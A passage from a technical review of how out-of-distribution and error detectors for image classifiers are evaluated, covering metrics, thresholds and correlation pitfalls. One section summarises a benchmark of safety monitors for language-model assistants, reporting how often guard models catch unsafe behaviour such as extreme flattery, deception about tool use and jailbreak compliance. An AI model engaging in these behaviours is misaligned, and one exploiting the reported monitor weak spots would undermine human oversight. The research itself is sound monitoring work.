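The classifier and its predictions were the same in all of these rows. On the same test, max-logit had an AUROC of 92.8% and the Mahalanobis score had 90.4%, and neither score passes through the softmax. A researcher who used the standard 32-bit setting would therefore have found that both beat MSP at detecting errors, when in fact MSP was better than either.

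The loss was also large on BREEDS, where the transformer's AUROC fell from 94.35% at 64 bits to 88.88% at 32. The less confident convolutional networks lost almost nothing. Jaeger and colleagues, who used 64 bits for their own results, recommend either converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them all by a constant before the softmax, so that fewer probabilities round to 1. Published comparisons that rank MSP below another score on a very confident network are suspect if no such precaution is reported.

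### Leaving out errors on familiar images

FD-Shifts makes an exception to its error label when it tests detectors on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues remove the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, so the detector only has to separate correct predictions on familiar images from new-class images. They argue that the standard OOD test wrongly rewards a detector for giving these errors low scores, but that counting them as errors would make the test less specific to new classes.

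Removing the classifier's errors from the standard OOD test can change how scores rank. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and new classes from CIFAR-10, MSP rose from seventh to second of twelve scores by AUROC, while max-logit averaged over dropout passes fell from first to sixth. On SVHN, where the classifier makes few errors on familiar images, the rankings hardly changed.

Removing the errors makes sense for finding out how a detector handles new classes. But it means that no test in FD-Shifts contains both kinds of error, although a deployed system would meet both and might have only one threshold for them. A detector could do well on unshifted errors and on new classes separately, yet give the two kinds such different scores that no single threshold catches both. Adding up results from the separate tests wouldn't reveal this. (If a system uses a different score for each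 kind of error, it needs a different measure, such as the adaptation of AURC in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026).)

The exception also weakens the link to the classifier that motivated AURC. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a better classifier still gets some credit, because it leaves more correct predictions in the test, but this credit is small. On CIFAR-100, the transformer makes about a third as many errors on familiar images as the convolutional network with dropout. Adding 10,000 new-class images and removing the familiar errors gives the two classifiers accuracies of 45.2% and 40.5%, a gap of 4.7 points. With the familiar errors left in, the gap would have been about 7.6 points.

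New classes also make up between about 30% and 80% of the images in most of these tests, so the size of an AURC depends mostly on that share. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with new classes from CIFAR-10, even a perfect detector would have an AURC × 1000 of about 189. The Mahalanobis score's 219 is therefore a much better result than its 158 under sub-class shift.

### How AUGRC changed the rankings

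In 2024, Traub and colleagues rescored FD-Shifts with AUGRC. They compared thirteen scores, some of which used rescaled logits, on the convolutional networks and ranked them on 500 bootstrap samples of each unshifted test set. The top three changed on five of the six datasets when AUGRC replaced AURC. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers' reservation score rose from eighth to third, and the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout fell from fifth to seventh. Significance tests suggested that the rankings were stable under each measure, so random variation in the test images does not explain the differences between the two measures' rankings.

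However, part of the change comes from how settings were chosen. Some methods have settings that are selected on validation data, and for the headline comparison Traub and colleagues selected them separately for each measure. On BREEDS, this put one variant of DeepGamblers seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC, but with the same settings for both measures it ranked first under AURC and second under AUGRC. In their rankings with identical settings on the original test sets, the two measures have the same top three methods, ignoring order, on four of the six datasets. The choice of measure matters, but less for the leading methods than the headline figure suggests.

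The main finding of FD-Shifts, that no score consistently beat MSP across all the tests, held up under AUGRC, although averaging MSP over dropout passes improved it in most of them. This is a check on the measure and not an independent replication, because Traub and colleagues reused the 2022 experimental setup and needed no new training. They also left out the vision transformer and the Mahalanobis score, so the comparison between feature distance and MSP still dates from 2022 and rests on one feature-distance score and one transformer architecture.

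## One score or two, and where to set the threshold

A detector with a single score has to rank both misclassified familiar inputs and inputs from new classes above correctly classified inputs, even though the two kinds may be suspect for different reasons.

For example, a dog that looks like a cat may get an MSP of only 0.51 while its features lie close to many training images, so only MSP gives a warning. A bus may get a high MSP while its features lie far from all three classes, so only the distance gives a warning. But some misclassified familiar images get a very high MSP, and near-OOD inputs can lie close to a known class.

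Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that a system doesn't need to tell misclassified familiar inputs from OOD inputs if it will reject both. One score is enough if it ranks both above correctly classified inputs. They also explain why many OOD scores don't. Training makes the softmax output approximate the probability of each class given the input, so scores computed from that output should be the best guide to whether a prediction on a familiar input is right. Energy, max-logit and the Mahalanobis score are not computed from it.

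Xia and Bouganis compared energy with MSP on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist photographs as the new classes. Energy did better on the standard OOD test but no better at separating new-class images from correctly classified familiar ones. Its advantage came from scoring misclassified familiar images more like correctly classified ones, much as Yang and colleagues found for max-logit.

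### Merging two scores into one

Xia and Bouganis's remedy, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), starts from MSP or entropy and raises the score when the features look unusual. It measures unusualness either by the sum of the absolute feature values, which tends to be lower for OOD inputs, or by the residual, the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation in the training data. Xia and Bouganis didn't expect either measure to identify errors on familiar images.

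With their default settings, and with signs chosen so that higher means more suspect, the version based on MSP is

$$s_{\text{SIRC}}(x) = (1 - \text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{\,z-3}\right),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the unusualness of $x$ exceeds its average on familiar data. Setting it up therefore requires no OOD examples. The table applies the formula to four imagined photographs.

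| Photograph | MSP | $z$ | $1-\text{MSP}$ | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dog from the earlier example | 0.844 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.16 |
| Dog resembling a cat | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Bus | 0.99 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

MSP can't distinguish the bus from the clear dog, but SIRC ranks the bus above two of the three dogs. The order of the dogs stays the same because the second factor is close to 1 for any input with ordinary features.

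In a weighted sum of the two scores, as in ViM, giving the second score enough weight to catch more new-class images also lets its ordinary variation change the order of the familiar ones. GradNorm multiplies two quantities, and Xia and Bouganis note that adding a constant to one of them would completely change how such a product behaves. SIRC avoids this sensitivity by measuring $z$ relative to familiar data.

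However, SIRC works poorly on extremely confident predictions. If MSP is 0.999999, the features must be about 15 standard deviations from normal before the input ranks as more suspect than the dog with an MSP of 0.844. If MSP rounds to exactly 1, the score is zero however strange the features are, so computing the softmax in 64 bits matters here too.

Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC consistently matched or beat MSP at rejecting both OOD inputs and errors on familiar inputs, across several convolutional networks and many OOD datasets. They also found that how the detectors compared depended on the share of OOD inputs and on the penalty for accepting an OOD input relative to accepting an error on a familiar one. An engineer can choose the penalties but will rarely know the share of OOD inputs in advance.

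### Keeping the scores separate

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes a double rule that accepts a prediction only if an OOD score and a score for errors on familiar inputs are each below its own threshold. On a plot with one score on each axis, the accepted inputs fill a rectangle, whereas SIRC's accepted region has a curved edge.

The paper evaluates this rule with two measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS means "double scoring". Suppose a pair of thresholds accepts $m$ inputs, of which $c$ are familiar and correctly classified, and the test set contains $n$ familiar inputs in total. Precision is $c/m$, recall is $c/n$, and their harmonic mean is

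$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{m+n}.$$

DS-F1 is the highest $F_1$ that any pair of thresholds achieves. For example, if the test set has 100 familiar images and a pair accepts 70 correct predictions, 5 errors on familiar images and 15 new-class images, $F_1$ is 140/190, or 0.74. The positives here are correct predictions to accept, whereas in Guérin and colleagues' comparison they are errors to flag. Because $n$ includes familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, even a perfect detector can't reach 1. With a classifier that is 81.8% accurate, the limit is 0.90.

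DS-AURC adapts AURC, the average selective risk over all coverages. Coverage here is the share of familiar inputs accepted, not of all inputs, and every accepted OOD input counts as an error. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so for each coverage, DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk.

The table gives results for DeiT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. F1 is shown as a percentage. The near-OOD images come from two sets that resemble ImageNet, and the far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The rows with two scores use DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

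| Scores | F1, near | F1, far | AURC × 1000, near | AURC × 1000, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.55 | 79.05 | 241 | 98 |
| Mahalanobis | 68.60 | 78.12 | 252 | 99 |
| SIRC (MSP and feature size) | 70.43 | 78.87 | 245 | 102 |
| MSP and energy, two thresholds | 70.55 | 79.05 | 241 | 98 |
| MSP and nearest neighbour, two thresholds | 70.55 | 79.10 | 229 | 79 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis, two thresholds | 70.56 | 79.26 | 226 | 77 |

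Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP lowers the area by 21% on far-OOD data but by only 6% on near-OOD data. On far-OOD data the two scores do about equally well alone and much better together, so they must be flagging different inputs. Energy adds almost nothing. F1 hardly changes whichever score is added. The reduction in area comes from other coverages, so a user who wants the best balance of precision and recall gains little from a second score on this test.

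SIRC did slightly worse than MSP here, but Xia and Bouganis had tested it only on convolutional networks. On one trained on CIFAR-100, the same version of SIRC lowered AURC × 1000 from 203 to 199 on near-OOD data and from 368 to 355 on far-OOD data.

### Does the second score help on new data?

On the paper's measures, two scores provably never do worse than one. If one score's threshold is loose enough to accept every input, only the other score affects the decision. The search over pairs of thresholds therefore includes every rule that uses a single score, so the best pair can't do worse than the best of those rules.

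This guarantee depends on choosing the thresholds on the test data. Even random numbers used as the second score could only improve DS-AURC or leave it unchanged. An improvement in every row of a results table is therefore no evidence that the second score helps. A large improvement is better evidence, but it still tends to overstate the benefit because DS-AURC uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk on the test data at each coverage.

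Some of the published values also conflict with the definition. On CIFAR-100 with near-OOD data, the paper reports a DS-F1 of 67.46 when ViM is the OOD score and MSP the score for familiar errors, but 47.25 when they swap roles. The rule accepts an input only if both scores pass, so swapping their roles shouldn't change the result. Both values should also be at least 67.42, the value for MSP alone. The paper attributes the low figure to ViM's weakness on familiar inputs, but a fault in the threshold search is a more likely explanation.

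It is fairer to choose the thresholds on one OOD dataset and test them on another. The paper did this for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with MSP and ReAct as the two scores. It chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and tested them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Scores | F1 on CIFAR-10, where thresholds were chosen | F1 on MNIST, same thresholds | F1 on MNIST, best possible thresholds |
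|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With the best thresholds for MNIST, combining MSP and ReAct still beat using either score alone, by 1.6 points over MSP and 1.1 over ReAct. But with the thresholds from CIFAR-10, the pair fell 5.9 points short of its best possible result, and either score alone would have beaten it with the right threshold. The pair's best MSP threshold dropped from 0.927 on CIFAR-10 to 0.371 on MNIST. The pair's lead is tentative because the experiment covers only one pair of OOD datasets and gives no confidence intervals.

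### Why a good ranking does not supply a threshold

A high AUROC means that good thresholds exist for a particular test set, but it doesn't give their values. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that benchmarks treat each OOD dataset as a separate problem, while a deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs. This affects FPR95 only when OOD inputs are the positives, because the threshold then changes with each OOD dataset instead of staying the same, as it does when ID inputs are the positives.

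They illustrated the problem with ODIN, a version of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, one fixed threshold flagged 5% of familiar images, and another, chosen with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, flagged 19.6%.

| OOD dataset | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 19.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
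| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| SVHN | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |

The detector missed half the SVHN images at the stricter limit on false alarms, despite an AUROC of 89.9%. These figures use the outlier label, but the same problem arises with the error label.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose measuring how far apart the scores are as well as how well they rank inputs. They plot the false-positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and average the areas under the two curves. They call the result the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), and lower is better. The area under the false-positive curve equals the mean score of ID inputs, and the area under the miss-rate curve equals one minus the mean score of OOD inputs, so

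$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \bar s_{\text{ID}} - \bar s_{\text{OOD}}\right).$$

AUTC therefore depends only on the gap between two averages. If every ID input scores 0.4 and every OOD input scores 0.6, AUROC is 1 and AUTC is 0.4. Stretching the scale so that 0.4 becomes 0.1 and 0.6 becomes 0.9 lowers AUTC to 0.1, although the detector can still make the same decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to rescaling. It is a serious weakness if the engineer sets the threshold to flag a chosen share of ID inputs, because that method gives the same decisions on any scale.

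They also leave open whether wider separation makes a detector more robust. In their experiment, the miss rate changed most between the two thresholds on the datasets with the worst AUTC. But those datasets also had the worst AUROC, so the result doesn't show that AUTC adds information beyond AUROC. Their advice to use one threshold for all OOD datasets, and to choose it without looking at the test sets, is sound whether or not AUTC is a useful metric.

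### Choosing a threshold before the shift is known

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared ways to choose a threshold when the target is the error label. They tested MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box on six networks. Each network faced nine threats in turn, of the same kinds as in Guérin and colleagues' comparison (new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks). For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets of data:

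- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

They always tested on separate familiar images and separate examples of the one threat.

Dang and colleagues first tuned the threshold to maximise F1, this time with errors as the positives, and in 116 of 864 runs the resulting threshold rejected every test input. The cause was a high share of errors in the tuning data. If 80% of the predictions there are wrong, rejecting everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, which a real detector may not beat. To fix this, the researchers tried balancing the tuning data by repeating examples from the smaller group. They also tried maximising the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct predictions accepted,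 which is zero if the detector rejects everything.

Thresholds worked best when the threat was known in advance. When it wasn't, adding the other eight threats to the tuning data didn't help. Tuning on familiar images alone with the g-mean gave higher g-means in the test than tuning on familiar images plus other threats with balanced F1, and F1 did not differ significantly. Adding the other eight threats made the threshold worse even when the tuning data included the right one. Dang and colleagues suggest that mixing threats spreads the scores of both right and wrong predictions too widely. The mixture includes altered images that the network still classifies correctly and nearly invisible attacks that make it fail.

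Setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions, the usual convention, also did worse on both F1 and g-mean than tuning it with the g-mean. It caught fewer errors but raised fewer false alarms, so it might still suit someone who particularly wants to avoid false alarms. The statistical tests compared how consistently one method beat another across 216 cases, so they don't show the size of the differences. The cases also share only six networks.

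### Detection at low false-positive rates

When errors are rare, most of a detector's threshold range is useless in practice. If a classifier gets 100 of 100,000 inputs wrong, a threshold that flags 5% of its correct predictions produces 4,995 false alarms, about 50 for every error. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces the total to about 100 false alarms, or about one for every error.

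AUROC gives little information about performance at low false-positive rates. A detector that ranks 20% of errors above every correct prediction and the rest at random has an AUROC of 0.60. A second detector, with normally distributed scores, might have the same AUROC because it is slightly better than chance on all errors. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first catches 20% of errors and the second about 0.3%. It is therefore useful to report the share of errors caught at false-positive rates such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the low rates are visible.

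Measuring a false-positive rate as low as 0.1% requires a large test set. With 2,000 correct predictions, that rate means two false alarms, so one unusual input can move the threshold a long way.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how well monitors of language models perform at low false-positive rates. Its benchmark, MOOD, tests whether a monitor can flag conversations in which an AI assistant behaves unsafely. The usual monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven. The excluded failures include extreme flattery, deception about the use of software tools, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed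 to defeat safety training.

They combined the guard model's score with two OOD scores in a weighted sum. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal features from those of safe training conversations. The other was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. They gave the OOD scores the largest weight that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They used no examples of the seven new failures to set the weight or the threshold.

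For a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, adding the OOD scores raised average recall from 39% to 45%. This average covers eight test sets, one for each of the seven new failures and one of familiar unsafe conversations. The guard model alone already caught 91% of the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven new failures only, average recall rose from about 31% to 39%. Both setups used the same base model and had a false-positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations. The table shows how the average over all eight sets changes with that rate.

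| False-positive rate on familiar safe conversations | Average recall, guard model alone | Average recall, with both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 50.2% |

The gain shrank to 1.8 points at the strictest setting, where the threshold depends on the 11 or so highest-scoring of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations. The gain also varied by type of failure, with recall rising from 46% to 70% on jailbreaks but only from 0% to 0.6% on insecure code. Averaged over all eight sets, the gain was about 5 to 8 points for five of the six base models but only 0.4 for the largest Gemma model.

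The comparison didn't hold the false-positive rate on unfamiliar safe conversations constant. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the version with both OOD scores flagged 97.8%. With only the Mahalanobis score added, it flagged 98.4%. Including 20 Swahili conversations in the data used to fit that score cut that rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall. A developer can make this correction only after finding out which safe conversations the monitor flags.

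## Correlations across datasets and models

The correlations and AUROCs described so far treat each input as one observation, with a score and an error label. Many studies of detectors instead use whole datasets or trained networks as observations. Some average the scores over each dataset and check whether datasets with higher averages have higher error rates. Others compute one value per network and check whether networks with better values are more accurate. A strong correlation across datasets or networks can occur with no correlation across inputs, and sometimes with a correlation in the opposite direction.

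### Separating datasets without separating errors

Suppose a classifier gets 5 of 100 familiar inputs wrong and 60 of 100 covariate-shifted inputs wrong. As in the earlier brightness example, the detector only separates the two datasets, giving every familiar input a score of 0 and every shifted input a score of 1. Its OOD-detection AUROC is therefore 1.

To get the error-detection AUROC for all 200 inputs together, pair each of the 65 errors with each of the 135 correct predictions, which gives 8,775 pairs. In 5,700 pairs the error is on a shifted input and the correct prediction on a familiar one, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 200 pairs it is the other way round, and the detector ranks them wrongly. The remaining 2,875 pairs come from a single dataset and are tied. The AUROC is therefore

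$$\frac{5700 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2875}{8775} = 0.81.$$

Within each dataset, every input gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. If someone receives only shifted inputs, the detector flags all of them, and its scores don't help find the 60 errors.

Suppose a second detector ranks an error above a correct prediction 75% of the time, whichever datasets the two inputs come from. Its pooled error-detection AUROC is 0.75 and its OOD-detection AUROC is only 0.64. Both are lower than the first detector's, but only the second detector can find errors within a dataset.

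The pooled figure also depends on how many inputs each dataset contributes. With 1,000 familiar inputs instead of 100, and the same error rate, the first detector's pooled AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.75.

Researchers should therefore report error detection both within each dataset and on the pooled data. To summarize the within-dataset results in one figure, they can count only pairs in which both inputs come from the same dataset. The pooled figure is still necessary because a deployed system may use one threshold for familiar and shifted inputs. It is also the only option for new-class datasets, which contain no correct predictions to compare the errors with.

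Real detectors can come close to the first one in this example. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One detector, GRAM, checks correlations between features in layers throughout the network. The table gives mean AUROCs as percentages.

| Score | Wrong against right, familiar images only | OOD against right familiar images | OOD against wrong familiar images |
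|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM separates OOD images from familiar ones well, but on familiar images it finds errors no better than chance (50%). Krumpl and colleagues count this as a strength because they want an OOD detector to respond to the shift, not to whether the prediction is correct. A user who wants warnings of errors would consider it a failure.

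### Average scores and the amount of shift

An ordinary OOD test has no independent scale for how far an OOD dataset lies from the training data. In *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) create one by adding noise to the images of an in-distribution test set, or by blurring, darkening or rotating them, in steps of increasing strength. At each step they average a detector's confidence over the whole test set. They then compute Spearman's correlation between the strength of the distortion and the average confidence. The correlation is −1 if average confidence falls at every step.

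| Score | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, blur | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.22 | −0.88 | 0.71 | −1.00 |
| Energy | −0.62 | −0.88 | 0.63 | −0.93 |
| Mahalanobis | −1.00 | 0.41 | −1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbour | −0.36 | −0.88 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

On ImageNet, average MSP tended to rise as the images got noisier, and confidence under the Mahalanobis score rose with blur. More images would therefore pass a fixed threshold as these distortions got worse. The paper's own detector, which uses recurring visual patterns, had the best average correlation over all the distortions, 0.75 against 0.54 for MSP once the signs are aligned.

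But this correlation has only one observation per distortion strength. Averages of 0.800, 0.799 and 0.798 give a correlation of −1, even though such a small decline would be useless in practice. A detector that only measured the noise would also get −1 while giving the same score to every image at a given noise level.

The calculation does not use the classifier's errors either. When Xu-Darme and colleagues rotated images from 0° to 180°, average confidence had local peaks, at angles such as 45° for CIFAR-10 and 90° for ImageNet, rather than falling steadily. They suggest that the networks may be partly insensitive to those rotations. If the networks do make fewer errors at those angles, a detector that tracks error should become more confident there, which would lower its score on this benchmark.

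In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that "out-of-distribution" is vague in the same way as "heap" in the sorites paradox, where removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. For example, "African bush elephant" can count as a new class for a classifier that knows "African elephant". Guérin and colleagues had answered a similar problem by switching to the error label, whereas Long and colleagues measure how far each image has shifted.

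To do this they use CLIP's shared feature space for images and texts. They write captions that change either the object or the style, and learn a rotation of the feature space that puts object information in one half of the vector and style information in the other. They then apply the rotation to images from ImageNet-21K. An image's semantic shift is its distance, in the object half, to its tenth-nearest neighbour among the familiar ImageNet images. Its covariate shift is the same measure in the style half. They divide each kind of shift into eight levels, which produces 64 groups of images, although some are too small to use.

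Long and colleagues measured how well detectors on a ResNet-50 separated each group from familiar ImageNet images, then calculated Pearson's correlation between AUROC and the shift level. For semantic shift, the correlation was 0.97 for MSP, 0.98 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.91 for GradNorm. The slopes differed much more, with each level adding 5.6 points of AUROC for MSP, 6.6 for nearest neighbour and only 1.3 for GradNorm. The correlations are calculated from eight averages, which leave out most of the variation between images, so Long and colleagues sensibly report the slope too.

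Long and colleagues found that the results for style depended on the images used. On ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell as the style moved away from the familiar images (correlation −0.91). On a second collection, which they generated in 51 styles such as papercut and stained glass, the AUROC rose (correlation 0.99). They suggest that a mild change of style obscures the object, while an extreme one makes the image itself look foreign.

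A detector score that responds strongly to semantic shift could be good for error detection, since a classifier that calls an African bush elephant an African elephant has hardly made a mistake, while any label it gives an image from a distant class is plainly wrong. A weak response to style is good only if the classifier still labels the images correctly. Testing either claim would require the classifier's predictions within each of the 64 groups.

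### Radar images

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* examines the classifier's answers. The experiments used 50 copies of a small ResNet, trained to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. The detector used the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ and a threshold meant to flag 1% of the noisy simulated images.

In all four of the networks examined closely, out of 50, the detector flagged a larger share of clean simulated images than of real radar measurements, even though the networks classified the simulated images more accurately. In the most accurate of the four, the detector flagged 90.6% of the simulated images and 32.1% of the measured ones, while accuracy was 93.5% on the simulated images and 87.2% on the measured ones. Accuracy on the simulated images was high partly because 806 of the 1,345 were the clean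 originals of noisy training images. Even so, anyone judging the two datasets by the share flagged would have wrongly expected higher accuracy on the measured images.

Within a dataset, however, the networks tended to be less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones. This was true in 14 of the 16 comparisons across four networks and four radar datasets. Pooling the datasets can hide this difference. The table shows one network's accuracy, with the bottom row calculated from the published counts.

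| Images | Accuracy when not flagged | Accuracy when flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 99.9% (695 images) | 98.3% (650 images) |
| Measured | 82.8% (1,132 images) | 72.3% (213 images) |
| Both together | 89.3% (1,827 images) | 91.9% (863 images) |

The network is less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones within each dataset, but more accurate on them when the two datasets are combined. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because three-quarters of the flagged images are simulated, and the network has high accuracy on simulated images. Pooling makes the detector look worse here than it does within each dataset, whereas it made the detector in the 200-input example look better.

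For each dataset, another analysis measured the correlation across the 50 networks between accuracy and the share of images that the detector classified as familiar.

| Test images | Pearson's $r$ across 50 networks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy simulated | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Clean simulated | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Measured | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Measured from a higher angle | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Only the measured images gave a statistically significant correlation, and its $r$ of 0.36 accounts for just 13% of the variance in accuracy. The authors conclude that OOD detection can't replace a measure of a network's performance. Their evidence supports this for comparisons between datasets and between networks, but the flags did weakly predict errors on single inputs. On the measured images, treating the flag as a yes-or-no score gives an error-detection AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64, depending on the network.

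### Ranking networks by predicted accuracy

A team with several trained networks may want to know which will do best on new data before anyone has labelled it. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten methods for predicting this on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained networks. For each dataset, it computes the Spearman correlation across networks between the predicted score and the true accuracy.

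Average thresholded confidence, one of the simplest methods, predicts a network's accuracy on unlabelled images from its confidence. If the network gets 90% of a labelled validation set right, the method finds the confidence threshold that 90% of the validation images exceed. If 70% of the unlabelled images exceed the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Another method predicts accuracy from how often different networks agree on the new data.

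| Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected test set) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-A (images that fooled earlier networks) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from other hospitals) | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Both methods rank networks very well on corrupted images, which earlier papers had used most. Nearly all ten methods failed on CheXpert and two similar datasets, where the test images come from the group on which networks tend to do worst. Yu and colleagues give the example of networks trained to recognise blond hair from photographs in which most blond people are women. These networks label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, so a method based on confidence predicts high accuracy for blond men when it is actually low.

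Even a correlation of 0.99 in this table doesn't mean that the method can identify wrong predictions. Thresholded confidence estimates accuracy from how many images fall below the threshold, regardless of which ones they are. If 300 of 1,000 predictions are wrong and 300 images are below the threshold, the accuracy estimate is exact, even if the model classified most of those 300 images correctly.

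Average confidence can rank networks correctly by accuracy even when confidence is no better than chance at detecting errors within each network, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose three networks have accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80%, and each gives every image a confidence equal to its own accuracy. Average confidence ranks the networks perfectly, but the error-detection AUROC within each network is 0.5. Now suppose each network gives all its correct predictions slightly more confidence than its errors, but the less accurate networks have higher average confidence. Error detection is then perfect within each network, but average confidence ranks the networks in reverse order of accuracy.

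### Do more accurate classifiers detect better?

Another correlation across networks is between a classifier's accuracy on familiar images and how well a detector attached to it finds new classes. If the two rose together, improving the classifier would improve the detector without extra work.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, measured the correlation between accuracy and OOD-detection AUROC across 525 public ImageNet classifiers, with MSP as the main score. They took new classes from ImageNet-21K and measured each network's average confidence on each class. For each network, they then assembled groups of 1,000 classes at eleven levels of difficulty, with higher confidence meaning greater difficulty. At the first nine levels, the Spearman correlation was between 0.6 and 0.73. Among the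 most accurate fifth of the networks, it was 0.34 to 0.43.

Krumpl and colleagues found no such general relation in their 56 networks, where the overall Spearman correlation was 0.04. The correlation was 0.38 among networks no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.2%) and −0.08 among those at least as accurate.

The size of these correlations also depends on the unit of analysis. Their very small p-values imply that the calculation counted each combination of network, detector and OOD data separately, so differences between detectors obscure those between networks. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists each network's AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets. Across those 56 averages, the correlation is 0.76 up to the standard network's accuracy, −0.58 from there on, and 0.01 overall. The decline among the most accurate networks is therefore much clearer in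 these averages than in a correlation of −0.08. The most accurate network, at 80.9%, had an average AUROC of 74.3%, compared with 89.1% for the standard one.

The choice of networks helps explain the studies' results. Galil and colleagues compared many architectures, from small networks to large vision transformers. Larger networks may be better at both classification and detection, which would produce a correlation even if making a given network more accurate did nothing for detection. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, so their networks differ mainly in training.

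Their most accurate networks used training methods that make many detectors perform worse. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a little less than full probability. Krumpl and colleagues report that recipes using MixUp and CutMix squeeze the features into a smaller region and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and OOD images overlap more. Some detectors depend on the patterns these recipes change. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone.

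The choice of MSP also builds in part of the positive correlation. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{OOD}} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the terms on the right are the AUROCs for separating OOD images from correctly and wrongly classified familiar ones. With the averages for MSP given earlier, 90.7% and 67.7%, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% lifts the OOD-detection AUROC from 81.5% to 86.1%. MSP gets no better at handling either group. The classifier just makes fewer of the errors that MSP confuses with new classes. The same change adds about one point for the nearest-neighbour score and nothing for GRAM.

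This effect can't explain everything, since Krumpl and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they left out the misclassified familiar images. Neither study's main correlation concerns error detection, but Galil and colleagues also found that networks whose MSP better separated right from wrong predictions on familiar images tended to detect new classes better, with a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5. This pattern across networks using one score need not hold across different scores on the same networks. GRAM is much worse than MSP at finding errors on familiar images but still better at separating OOD images from familiar ones overall.

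### Calibration and log-likelihood

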